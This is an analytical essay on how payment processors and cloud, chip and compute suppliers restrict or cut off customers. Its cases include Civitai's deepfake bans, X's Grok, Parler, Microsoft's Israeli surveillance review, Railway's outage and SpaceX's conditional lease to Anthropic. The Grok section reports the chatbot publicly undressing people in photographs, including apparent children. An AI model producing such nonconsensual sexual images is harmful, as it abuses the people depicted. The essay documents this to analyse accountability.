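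In April Civitai tried narrower rules, banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, diapers and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money on models of real people and made those models harder to find. The list is strange as a safety policy, since a picture of a bank robber pointing a gun, for example, is legal and appears on many film posters.

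The new rules did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday. It said the processors had decided that Civitai was "still outside their comfort zone", a standard no merchant could check itself against. LA Weekly also attributed the decision to discomfort with AI-generated explicit content. Civitai urged users to buy a year's membership before the cutoff. The processor withdrew on 22 May, a day early and without warning.

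The same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) gave Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones as an example and described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, which wanted it done within the week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law signed that week that makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent.

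Payment pressure explains the timing of the ban better than the law does. The Take It Down Act gave websites a year to set up a system for removing nonconsensual intimate images on request. It is aimed at people who publish images and does not address hosting a model that can generate non-sexual images of a real person. But the law may well be the reason the payment companies asked for the ban, so the two causes are hard to separate.

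Civitai had promised cryptocurrency payments and direct bank transfers within about a week, and cards again by June, but cards did not return in June. Civitai relied on gift cards and various cryptocurrency schemes over the summer, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The content rules may also have caused some of the drop, since users who had come for the banned material had less reason to pay. Creators lost income too, including those who had never made anything sexual, because Civitai pays them out of a pool that depends on the previous month's revenue.

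Civitai also faced a restriction from a model supplier, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models. Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July, and Civitai removed the company's main models from its generator to comply, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

In October Civitai split its business in two. Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content, could take cards through Stripe, while the original site kept its sexual content and did not take cards. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credited Stripe's acceptance to the company's moderation system, which let payment companies see how much control it had over what users made. Users of the original site could also no longer spend free Buzz, which they earned by taking part rather than by paying, on sexual images. Civitai attributed this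 restriction partly to processors' requirements.

The split has lasted. In April 2026 Civitai moved its adult material to a separate address, civitai.red, which takes only cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a page by its competitor Sogni. According to Civitai's own notes from that autumn, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a creator can give the same model one title, description and cover for civitai.com and another for civitai.red. Software checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but people download the same file from both sites.

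### Tensor.Art

After the May ban, many Civitai users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing them. About seven weeks after the ban, in July 2025, Tensor.Art announced that within 72 hours it would restrict sexual content and models of real celebrities, and switch off the import tool. It blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities", as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports.

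Tensor.Art described the change as temporary. By November, however, it had apparently moved sexual content permanently from its main site to a separate paid service, much as Civitai had done. The two companies had faced the same demand a few months apart, and their matching responses suggest that the payment companies cared mostly about what appeared under the name they were processing payments for.

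### What the ban removed

The harm was substantial. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 models and other files on Civitai and found that 33,804, or 15%, imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that such models overwhelmingly target women, not all of them famous. Ghosh and colleagues cite a count of about 15 million downloads.

Civitai had always forbidden sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, explains that the rule did little good because users made the pictures without Civitai seeing them. They downloaded an AI model of an actress and another of a sexual act from Civitai, combined them on a home computer, and posted the result on Telegram or a pornography site.

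This is a good argument for the broad ban on models of real people. People can use a model to make pornography even if its maker labels it suitable for children, so Civitai could not delete only the harmful ones. The argument does not extend to finished pictures. A drawing of Indiana Jones threatened nobody, for example, although leaving up pictures of real people may make it harder for a site to notice new models of them.

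Judging by requests on Civitai, the specialist payment companies' demand in May was much more closely connected to the harm than the January ultimatum to remove everything sexual. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 "bounties" on the site from October 2023 to January 2025. In a bounty, a user offers Buzz for a model or picture. They classified 48% as adult content, a category that included some graphic violence, and 323 as requests to imitate a real person. Only 24 were in both groups. A ban on adult content would therefore have removed about 2,300 requests, but only 24 of the 323 for real people. Some of the other 299 probably ended up in sexual pictures anyway. A ban on imitating real people would have covered all 323.

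404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe handled payments for AI sites that people used to make non-consensual porn, although its rules excluded sex workers. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. Consenting performers were easier to recognise as part of the adult industry than software companies selling credits.

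### Where the models and their users went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger platform for sharing all kinds of AI models. Others presumably survive on smaller sites and home computers, because deleting the models from Civitai did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

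The deletions caused difficulties for a while. Maiberg watched a Telegram channel for nonconsensual pictures, where one prolific maker complained that the deletions "really affect me". More than 100 people joined a project to archive Civitai's models, but Civitai removed many before the group could copy them. Maiberg expected the effect to be short-lived, since the models' original makers could upload them elsewhere.

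Demand does not seem to have fallen. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks three websites where people post or request sexual deepfakes. It examines what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known such sites, closed a week later. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service.

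For each deepfake forum, the researchers built a comparison (a "synthetic control") from other pornographic forums on the same website, weighted so that their combined activity had risen and fallen with the deepfake forum's before the event. If the comparison predicted 1,000 posts in a later week and the deepfake forum had 1,500, the estimated effect was 500 extra posts. The researchers then ran the same procedure on the other forums to see how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

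| Forum | Average weekly posts after the event, compared with the prediction | Unlikely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Unclear, with only ten forums to compare |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |

The size of these effects is doubtful because the increase on Website A had begun in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April. The study also didn't measure the effect of withdrawing card payments. But it ran until the end of September 2025, which was late enough to cover the Civitai and Tensor.Art bans. Requests stayed high throughout, though they might have been higher without those bans.

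The victims are also increasingly private people rather than celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 discussions on the 4chan forum and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private people such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes the same shift, which it says earlier research overlooked. A ban on celebrity models does little for these victims, because Civitai's software can recognise a film star but cannot identify a private person.

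Pressure over card payments made the pictures less convenient to produce, at least for some months, and removed the tools for making them from the biggest site that offered such tools. This has some value for the women concerned. But the pressure also removed a wide range of lawful material, and there is no good evidence that fewer people were victimised.

### The attorneys general's letter

In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to cut off more sellers of deepfake tools. They wrote that sellers were taking payment through these services and displaying the companies' logos. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the letter, in which they asked the companies to refuse sellers they had been told about and to be "actively working to identify and remove" others. The companies do not appear to have answered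 publicly.

Attorneys general can sue companies, so a request from 47 of them puts some pressure on companies even without legal force. It is still better than the pressure on Civitai because the officials signed and published it, so a seller who objects knows whom to blame. They also named a specific harm and did not ask anyone to remove lawful pornography. The request's weak point is the phrase "deepfake tools", which plainly covers an app advertised for undressing women in photographs but may or may not cover a general image model that can do the same thing. A nervous processor will probably assume that it does.

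In March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters that gave the payment companies reason to worry about refusing too many customers as well.

### The contrast with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, its built-in chatbot, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Musk's xAI made Grok and owned X. When users replied to a woman's picture with an instruction, Grok publicly posted an altered version. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of nonconsensual sexual images on X, takes its title from this kind of request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

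No card network or large processor announced any action against X. On 9 January 2026, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed available, though Apple and Google may have pressed xAI privately. Also on 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool in public replies to paying subscribers. This made the payment companies' position more awkward, because people could now pay by card for a subscription to get the pictures.

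Governments dealt with xAI directly:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.
- California's attorney general began an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop producing the images.
- The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

In the middle of the month, X announced that Grok would no longer let any user, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

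Payment companies appear to have treated Civitai, a small company, more strictly than X, a large one. They would have had far more to lose by dropping X, and a supplier is least likely to cut off a customer when the profit from that customer easily covers the cost of checking it and any likely penalty. X's owner was also the richest man in the world and had sued companies that stopped advertising on the site.

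There are other explanations for why payment companies withdrew from Civitai but not from X. Civitai sold image generation, and about half of its bounties were for adult content, so a processor could reasonably classify the whole business as adult. X sells advertising and subscriptions to a social network, and pictures from Grok were a small part of what its customers paid for. Journalists had been reporting on abuse of Civitai's models since 2023, while X changed Grok about two weeks after the scandal broke. A bank that normally takes months to review a merchant may have barely started by then. Once several governments had opened investigations, a payment company could also sensibly leave the matter to them.

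These reasons explain why the card companies did not cut X off altogether. They explain less well why no payment company publicly demanded even a change to the image tool, when processors had been setting conditions of that sort for Civitai for months. Payment companies therefore probably treated X more leniently in part because it is larger, but the two companies' businesses are too different for a comparison to show how much size mattered.

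The governments' approach was also more precise. They could demand that xAI fix one feature without restricting the rest of X. A card network that refuses a merchant stops all of the merchant's sales, including those unrelated to the complaint.

### Why sexual pictures are easier to police than dangerous models

A processor's employee can open a website and see whether it sells pornography. The law also defines much of what is forbidden, including sexual images of children and intimate images published without consent. But Ghosh and colleagues found that Civitai's own ratings and OpenAI's moderation software disagreed about whether a bounty was adult content in 23% of cases. The disagreement fell to 16% when they counted Civitai's "R" rating, which covers partial nudity, as acceptable.

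A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon has no such visible sign, because its website shows the same empty text box as every other chatbot's. Specialists have to test the model to find out what it can do, and then somebody has to decide how much help is too much, which no card rule defines. Payment records are useless for this, because the processor sees the same $20 monthly payment whether a subscriber gets help with recipes or with a pathogen.

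A processor that tried to enforce a rule against "dangerous AI" would have to go by appearances, such as bad publicity or a product category that sounds risky. It could do better if a public authority had already made the technical judgement. For example, card networks make online pharmacies prove they are licensed, and a bank clerk can check a licence without knowing pharmacology.

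## Three customers whom cloud companies cut off

Civitai kept running for months without card payments, but a website that loses its cloud provider can go offline the same night. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in 2021, Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service in 2025, and Google cut off the hosting company Railway in 2026. None of these customers was a frontier AI developer, and none lost service over fears that its AI model was dangerous. But all three cloud companies also rent machines to frontier developers and might well treat them similarly.

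### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a conservative rival to Twitter that removed as few posts as it could. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. It had run on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, since 2018. Its contract required it to keep users' posts within Amazon's acceptable-use policy. The policy banned content that was "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable", according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

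On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and Parler gained many new users who expected him to move there. By its own admission, Parler had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On Saturday 9 January, Amazon emailed Parler to say that Parler had no effective way of complying with Amazon's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Amazon said it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday.

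The companies disagreed about how sudden the cut-off was. Amazon said it had complained repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Parler said it first learned that it was in serious breach only hours beforehand, and that Amazon had until then seemed keen to do more business with it. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon could have complained about particular posts without warning that it might close the whole account.

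Parler sued the morning after it went offline and asked for an order restoring service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Parler had relied on a clause that gave either company 30 days to fix a serious breach. But the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend service, which it had whenever it determined that Parler was in breach. Amazon could therefore choose whether to give Parler the 30 days. Parler also did not deny that some of its users' posts broke Amazon's policy, which weakened its case.

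Parler also claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. Parler had no evidence of an agreement, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. But Parler had not yet had a chance to demand Amazon's internal documents, and few customers could prove a secret deal within days of losing service. An AI developer that suspected Amazon or Google of cutting it off to help its own models would have to sue under a different part of antitrust law, because the provision Parler used covers only agreements between separate parties.

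Parler said it faced "extinction", but it conceded that money could compensate it for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein also held that the public interest did not favour making Amazon host violent posts so soon after the riot. The First Amendment did not help Parler, because it restrains governments, not private companies. The ruling allowed Parler to continue its lawsuit but left its website offline.

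The court took only ten days to rule, but Parler's social network was offline the whole time. On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). The social network returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A developer that needed tens of thousands of AI chips would probably have to wait much longer.

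### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Amazon could at least read Parler's posts. Microsoft had to judge a customer without looking at what the customer had stored.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft's employees also raised concerns, and the company reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025).

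On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a more specific allegation. It reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls, millions of them a day. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Staff protests continued during the review, and later in August protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Police arrested seven people and Microsoft fired four workers, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. Smith still promised to "get to the truth of how our services are being used", The Jerusalem Post reported. The review had begun before the occupation, but months of earlier protest may have made Microsoft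 more willing to act on the press reports.

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not confirm to reporters that it was Unit 8200.

The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to open their files in this kind of investigation. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services, which was consistent with parts of *The Guardian*'s report. Such records can show that a customer is storing a huge amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls.

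Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get itself. The first review had also used documents, and interviews with dozens of employees, but found nothing wrong. The second review probably did better because the journalists had told Microsoft what to look for. A cloud company that suspected an AI developer of recklessness would have a similar problem, and might learn nothing useful until one of the developer's employees spoke to a reporter.

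A cloud company's own staff may also keep information from it. A sales office that depends on one large customer has a reason not to ask how that customer uses the service. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026.

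Microsoft disabled only the services it connected with mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms forbid, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the company went over the decision with the ministry and invited the ministry to provide evidence that it had used the disabled services properly. Amazon gave Parler no comparable chance to respond, although it is unclear whether the ministry got its chance before or after Microsoft switched the services off.

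A narrow restriction spares a customer's legitimate work but is easier to get around. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit from moving the surveillance to one of them. An Israeli security official told the news agency that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

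Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a +972 Magazine investigation republished by The Wire. Amazon replied that it does not discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads".

Amazon might not have been able to refuse. In 2021, Amazon and Google signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus. Leaked Israeli documents indicate that the contract forbids both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms. A company that restricted it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Accepting these conditions reportedly helped Google and Amazon win the contract over Microsoft. Google says its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the contract, but it declined to say which of Israel's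 demands it had accepted.

Legal commentary in Lawfare treated Microsoft's decision as proof that private companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches", in this case against a state's surveillance programme. But withdrawing service can stop such a programme only if other suppliers also refuse to provide it, and if the leaked documents are accurate, two of the largest had promised not to refuse. There is no good evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft seems to have lost business. The Decoder reports that Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends in late 2026.

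The restriction may also have affected people outside the dispute. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the restriction is complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attack. He has asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him.

### Google and Railway

Railway hosts websites and apps for software developers who don't want to manage servers themselves. It has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services, APIs and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Railway owns some of its machines and rents others from Amazon and Google. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account by mistake.

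Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the outage, give a detailed timeline:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring system raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent request and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off |
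| 22:35 | Services on Amazon's and Railway's own machines start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | The last of the storage disks is ready |
| 01:38 | Railway's network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | Railway's main tools work, while some customers' services are still recovering |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident over |

Google reversed the suspension seven minutes after Railway's request. The outage still lasted roughly eight hours, because restoring the account did not restart the disks, machines and network connections, which engineers had to bring back separately. Railway's recovering systems then sent so many requests to GitHub, where many of Railway's customers keep their code, that GitHub began limiting them. This temporarily blocked logins and new software releases.

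The suspension also took down services that did not run on Google's machines. When somebody visits a website hosted by Railway, Railway's network has to look up which machine the site is on. The system that stored these locations ran on Google's cloud. Railway's other equipment held temporary copies of this information, so sites on Amazon's machines and Railway's own kept working at first. When the copies expired, visitors could no longer reach those sites, although the machines running them still worked. At the worst point, every service on Railway was unreachable.

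These customers had no account with Google that they could ask it to restore. Some didn't wait for Railway to recover. InfoQ (2026) quotes one business that made an "emergency migration" to Microsoft's cloud, partly because of earlier problems at Railway.

Railway says an automated action by Google wrongly suspended many accounts at once, with no warning to individual customers. Google had published no explanation when InfoQ covered the outage. TechRadar reported that the suspension followed "suspicious activity", a detail Railway did not include in its explanation. Without an explanation from Google, other customers could not tell whether they were at risk of the same mistake.

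Railway took responsibility for a design that let one supplier take everything down. It planned to spread its essential databases across Amazon's machines and its own, and to use Google only as a backup. That would limit the damage from another suspension, but Railway would have to pay for the extra protection, even though the error was Google's.

The harm from wrongful suspensions depends on how many people rely on the accounts, not just on how many accounts are suspended. If an automated system suspended 1,000 accounts and was wrong about ten, it would inconvenience ten people if those accounts belonged to hobbyists, but it would cut off millions if one belonged to Railway. A leading AI developer is in Railway's position because many other companies' products send requests to its models all day. Anthropic spreads its work over several clouds, but that protects its customers only if no essential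 system depends on a single cloud.

### What the standard terms allow

Parler and Railway were cut off so abruptly partly because standard cloud contracts give the supplier wide discretion. Amazon's 2021 policy prohibited activities that "may be harmful to others, our operations or reputation". A cloud company could apply those words to almost any AI developer with a frightening product. American bank examiners may no longer criticise a bank over its reputation, but that rule does not stop a cloud company from dropping a customer to protect its own reputation.

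The other general prohibitions are similarly broad. Amazon's and Google's policies forbid activities that cause "serious harm" to people, according to The Wire, and Microsoft's forbid any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". None of these phrases mentions the development of dangerous AI, though all of them could cover it. A cloud company could rely on them because it was sincerely worried about a model or because it wanted to get rid of a competitor.

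Microsoft also has a code of conduct for its AI services, which requires customers to use safeguards such as human oversight and access controls. These requirements fit a hospital that uses one of Microsoft's models better than a developer that rents chips to train its own. They don't specify which dangerous abilities a developer should test for, or what result should make it stop.

Cloud companies differ in how much notice they promise before suspending a customer. Amazon's 2021 contract let it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice", so the notice and the suspension could come at the same time. In recent years, Google's standard terms have usually given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, with exceptions for threats to Google's systems. Microsoft's have promised notice when that is reasonable. These promises are of little use if an automated system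 suspends the account before the customer is notified.

Standard contracts also typically exclude liability for lost profits and cap other damages at about a year's fees. A small company that pays $50,000 a year for cloud services could lose millions in sales during a wrongful suspension and recover $50,000 at most. The supplier therefore has little financial reason to check carefully before suspending a small customer.

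A frontier developer negotiates the contracts for its main supply of computing power individually, so it does not have to accept these terms. A customer that has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon, as Anthropic has, is in a good position to ask for a long notice period and an independent hearing. It could even ask the supplier to promise never to suspend it, as Israel reportedly did successfully.

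## SpaceX and Nvidia as suppliers that set conditions on AI companies

In 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX could take back the computing power it rented to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The same year, Nvidia reportedly told some of its cloud customers which AI companies they could rent its chips to.

### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built to train Musk's chatbot Grok. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, now wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with its senior staff, learning how they made sure their model Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him.

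Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but could take its machines back from any customer whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Roytburg (2026) noted in the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX later argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, that it did not have to publish the agreements. The termination terms in the two companies' prospectuses mention notice, but not harm to humanity.

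The price and length of the lease also took a while to establish. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Payments | Earliest exit for either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, less in the first two months | 90 days after notice |
| Late May | Musk's posts | Not given | After a "180-day lease" |
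| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | As on 20 May | About early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, about $3.1 billion a month from December | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

Payments run until May 2029 only if neither company cancels, so SpaceX never promised to supply Anthropic for three years. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) quotes Musk describing a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", which, read literally, would commit both companies for about 270 days. But according to the amended prospectus, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, making the minimum about 180 days. Musk's 180 days therefore probably already included the notice period, which he then counted again.

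Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for a lease that runs its full three years. According to the prospectus, SpaceX had guaranteed Anthropic about six months of computing power, worth at most $7.5 billion. The prospectus is the more reliable source because investors can sue over false statements in it.

The two companies enlarged the lease. By June it covered about 325,000 chips, some of them in the newer Colossus 2 data centre. Either company could have given notice from about August, when the initial period ended, but neither seems to have done so. By October the monthly price at full delivery was about two and a half times the June price, and neither company could give notice before January 2027. In November Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New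 Data Centres* (2026). That is more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1.

Anthropic's October prospectus shows how much it depends on SpaceX. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion in commitments from Anthropic to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX combined. Cape Fear Advisors says that SpaceX's monthly price at full delivery is higher than the average monthly cost of any other supplier Anthropic names, and that SpaceX's agreements are the only ones either side can end on 90 days' notice.

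### How much the condition adds to the contract

From January 2027, SpaceX can end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Its lawyers told the SEC that either company could do so "without adverse contractual consequences". The condition about humanity would therefore matter only if SpaceX wanted to act before then or in less than 90 days. SpaceX might be able to do that if the contract includes the condition, but it would probably be breaking the contract if the condition exists only in Musk's post.

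SpaceX also has a commercial reason to take the capacity back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes Musk as writing that he had asked for a short lease himself, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" in that case. Grok competes with Claude, and SpaceX trains Grok in Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents chips. If SpaceX gave notice in January, outsiders could not tell whether Claude had done something terrible or SpaceX needed the chips for Grok.

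Musk has not been consistent about the condition either. iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July he promised never to cut off Anthropic's access, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in May. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports that by November he was mocking the company's fears about superintelligence. The lease grew throughout, so what he says publicly about Anthropic seems to be a poor predictor of what SpaceX will do. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80% and thought the main risk was that Musk might change his mind.

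### Musk's condition as a form of regulation

The condition has some merit. Musk asked about safety before signing, when refusing would not have cut off anyone's service. He said publicly that supply depended on how the customer's AI behaved, and he described this as a policy for AI companies in general rather than a rule for Anthropic. Standard cloud terms forbid "harmful" uses but do not mention dangerous AI. If every large supplier asked the same questions, a developer without answers would find it harder to expand.

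But Musk has not published what he asked or what Anthropic told him, and a week of conversations cannot establish what a model can do. SpaceX also had strong reasons to be satisfied. It was about to sell shares to the public and wanted to show investors a large AI customer. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, partly because their chips did not match. Musk gave another reason for agreeing to the lease in his own post, writing that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

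The policy would be more convincing if SpaceX published its questions and asked them of every AI company it supplies. These companies include Google, which pays SpaceX about $920 million a month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

Nobody has defined "actions that harm humanity". A fraudster who uses Claude to write convincing emails in Polish harms people with its help, but he could do the same with any other capable chatbot, including Grok. If Claude puts translators out of work, people will disagree about whether that is harm or progress. The phrase also covers only what the AI does, so a developer that skipped every safety test would comply until its AI caused harm, unless SpaceX decided that the developer had stopped "taking the right steps", which Musk has not defined either.

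Musk did not say who would decide what counted as harm, and Willison presumed that Musk would. If so, the owner of a competing AI developer would decide whether Claude was too dangerous to run. He would also have limited evidence, because SpaceX, like other compute providers, does not normally see its customers' code. SpaceX would probably learn about any harm from the news, much as Microsoft learned about the Israeli surveillance. Musk's posts do not mention appeals or compensation for a wrong decision.

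Anthropic could survive losing SpaceX as a supplier. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. That estimate was made before the lease grew, and it assumes that Anthropic could find chips elsewhere. A PitchBook analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller developer because it spreads its work over several suppliers.

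The cost to SpaceX of dropping Anthropic depends on whether it could rent the chips to someone else. In its letter to the SEC, SpaceX wrote that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If so, SpaceX would lose only the difference between Anthropic's rent and the next customer's. If the next customer paid 5% less, that would be about $155 million a month rather than the full $3.1 billion. During a shortage, a supplier can therefore afford to cut off a customer for principled or arbitrary reasons.

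SpaceX may have exaggerated how easily it could replace Anthropic, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on the lease. Renting computing power to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Few other companies could take over a lease of this size at short notice.

Anthropic could keep running a dangerous model even if SpaceX took back the data centre. It used the extra capacity in May to raise customers' usage limits, so it could lower those limits again and keep running its most capable model on Amazon's or Google's machines. SpaceX would then use the chips for Grok or rent them to another developer, which might be less careful than Anthropic. The threat might still encourage Anthropic to be careful, but it would work better if Anthropic knew what SpaceX would count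 as careless.

SpaceX has been the customer in a similar dispute. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had recently bought, and set 12 November as the end date under a change-of-ownership clause. OpenAI said that other companies run by Musk had broken their contracts, but Musk had also sued OpenAI and competes with it. It is therefore hard to tell from *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) how much the decision was about the terms of service and how much it was about the rivalry.

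### Nvidia's guarantees for smaller cloud companies

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced a programme for small cloud companies that want its chips but cannot borrow enough to buy them. Lenders usually want to see signed customers first, and a small company may struggle to sign customers before it has any chips. The AI Compute Partnership deals with this in four steps:

1. Nvidia sells chips to the cloud company and gives it credit to help pay for them.
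2. The cloud company rents the chips to AI companies.
3. If some of the chips find no customer, Nvidia rents them itself. Lenders then know that the cloud company will have some income.
4. Nvidia takes a share of what the chips earn.

Nvidia has not disclosed its share. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026) cites a report that it could be 50% of revenue above a threshold. At that rate, with a hypothetical threshold of $600 million, a cloud company with $1 billion in annual revenue would owe Nvidia half of the extra $400 million, or $200 million, on top of the price of the chips.

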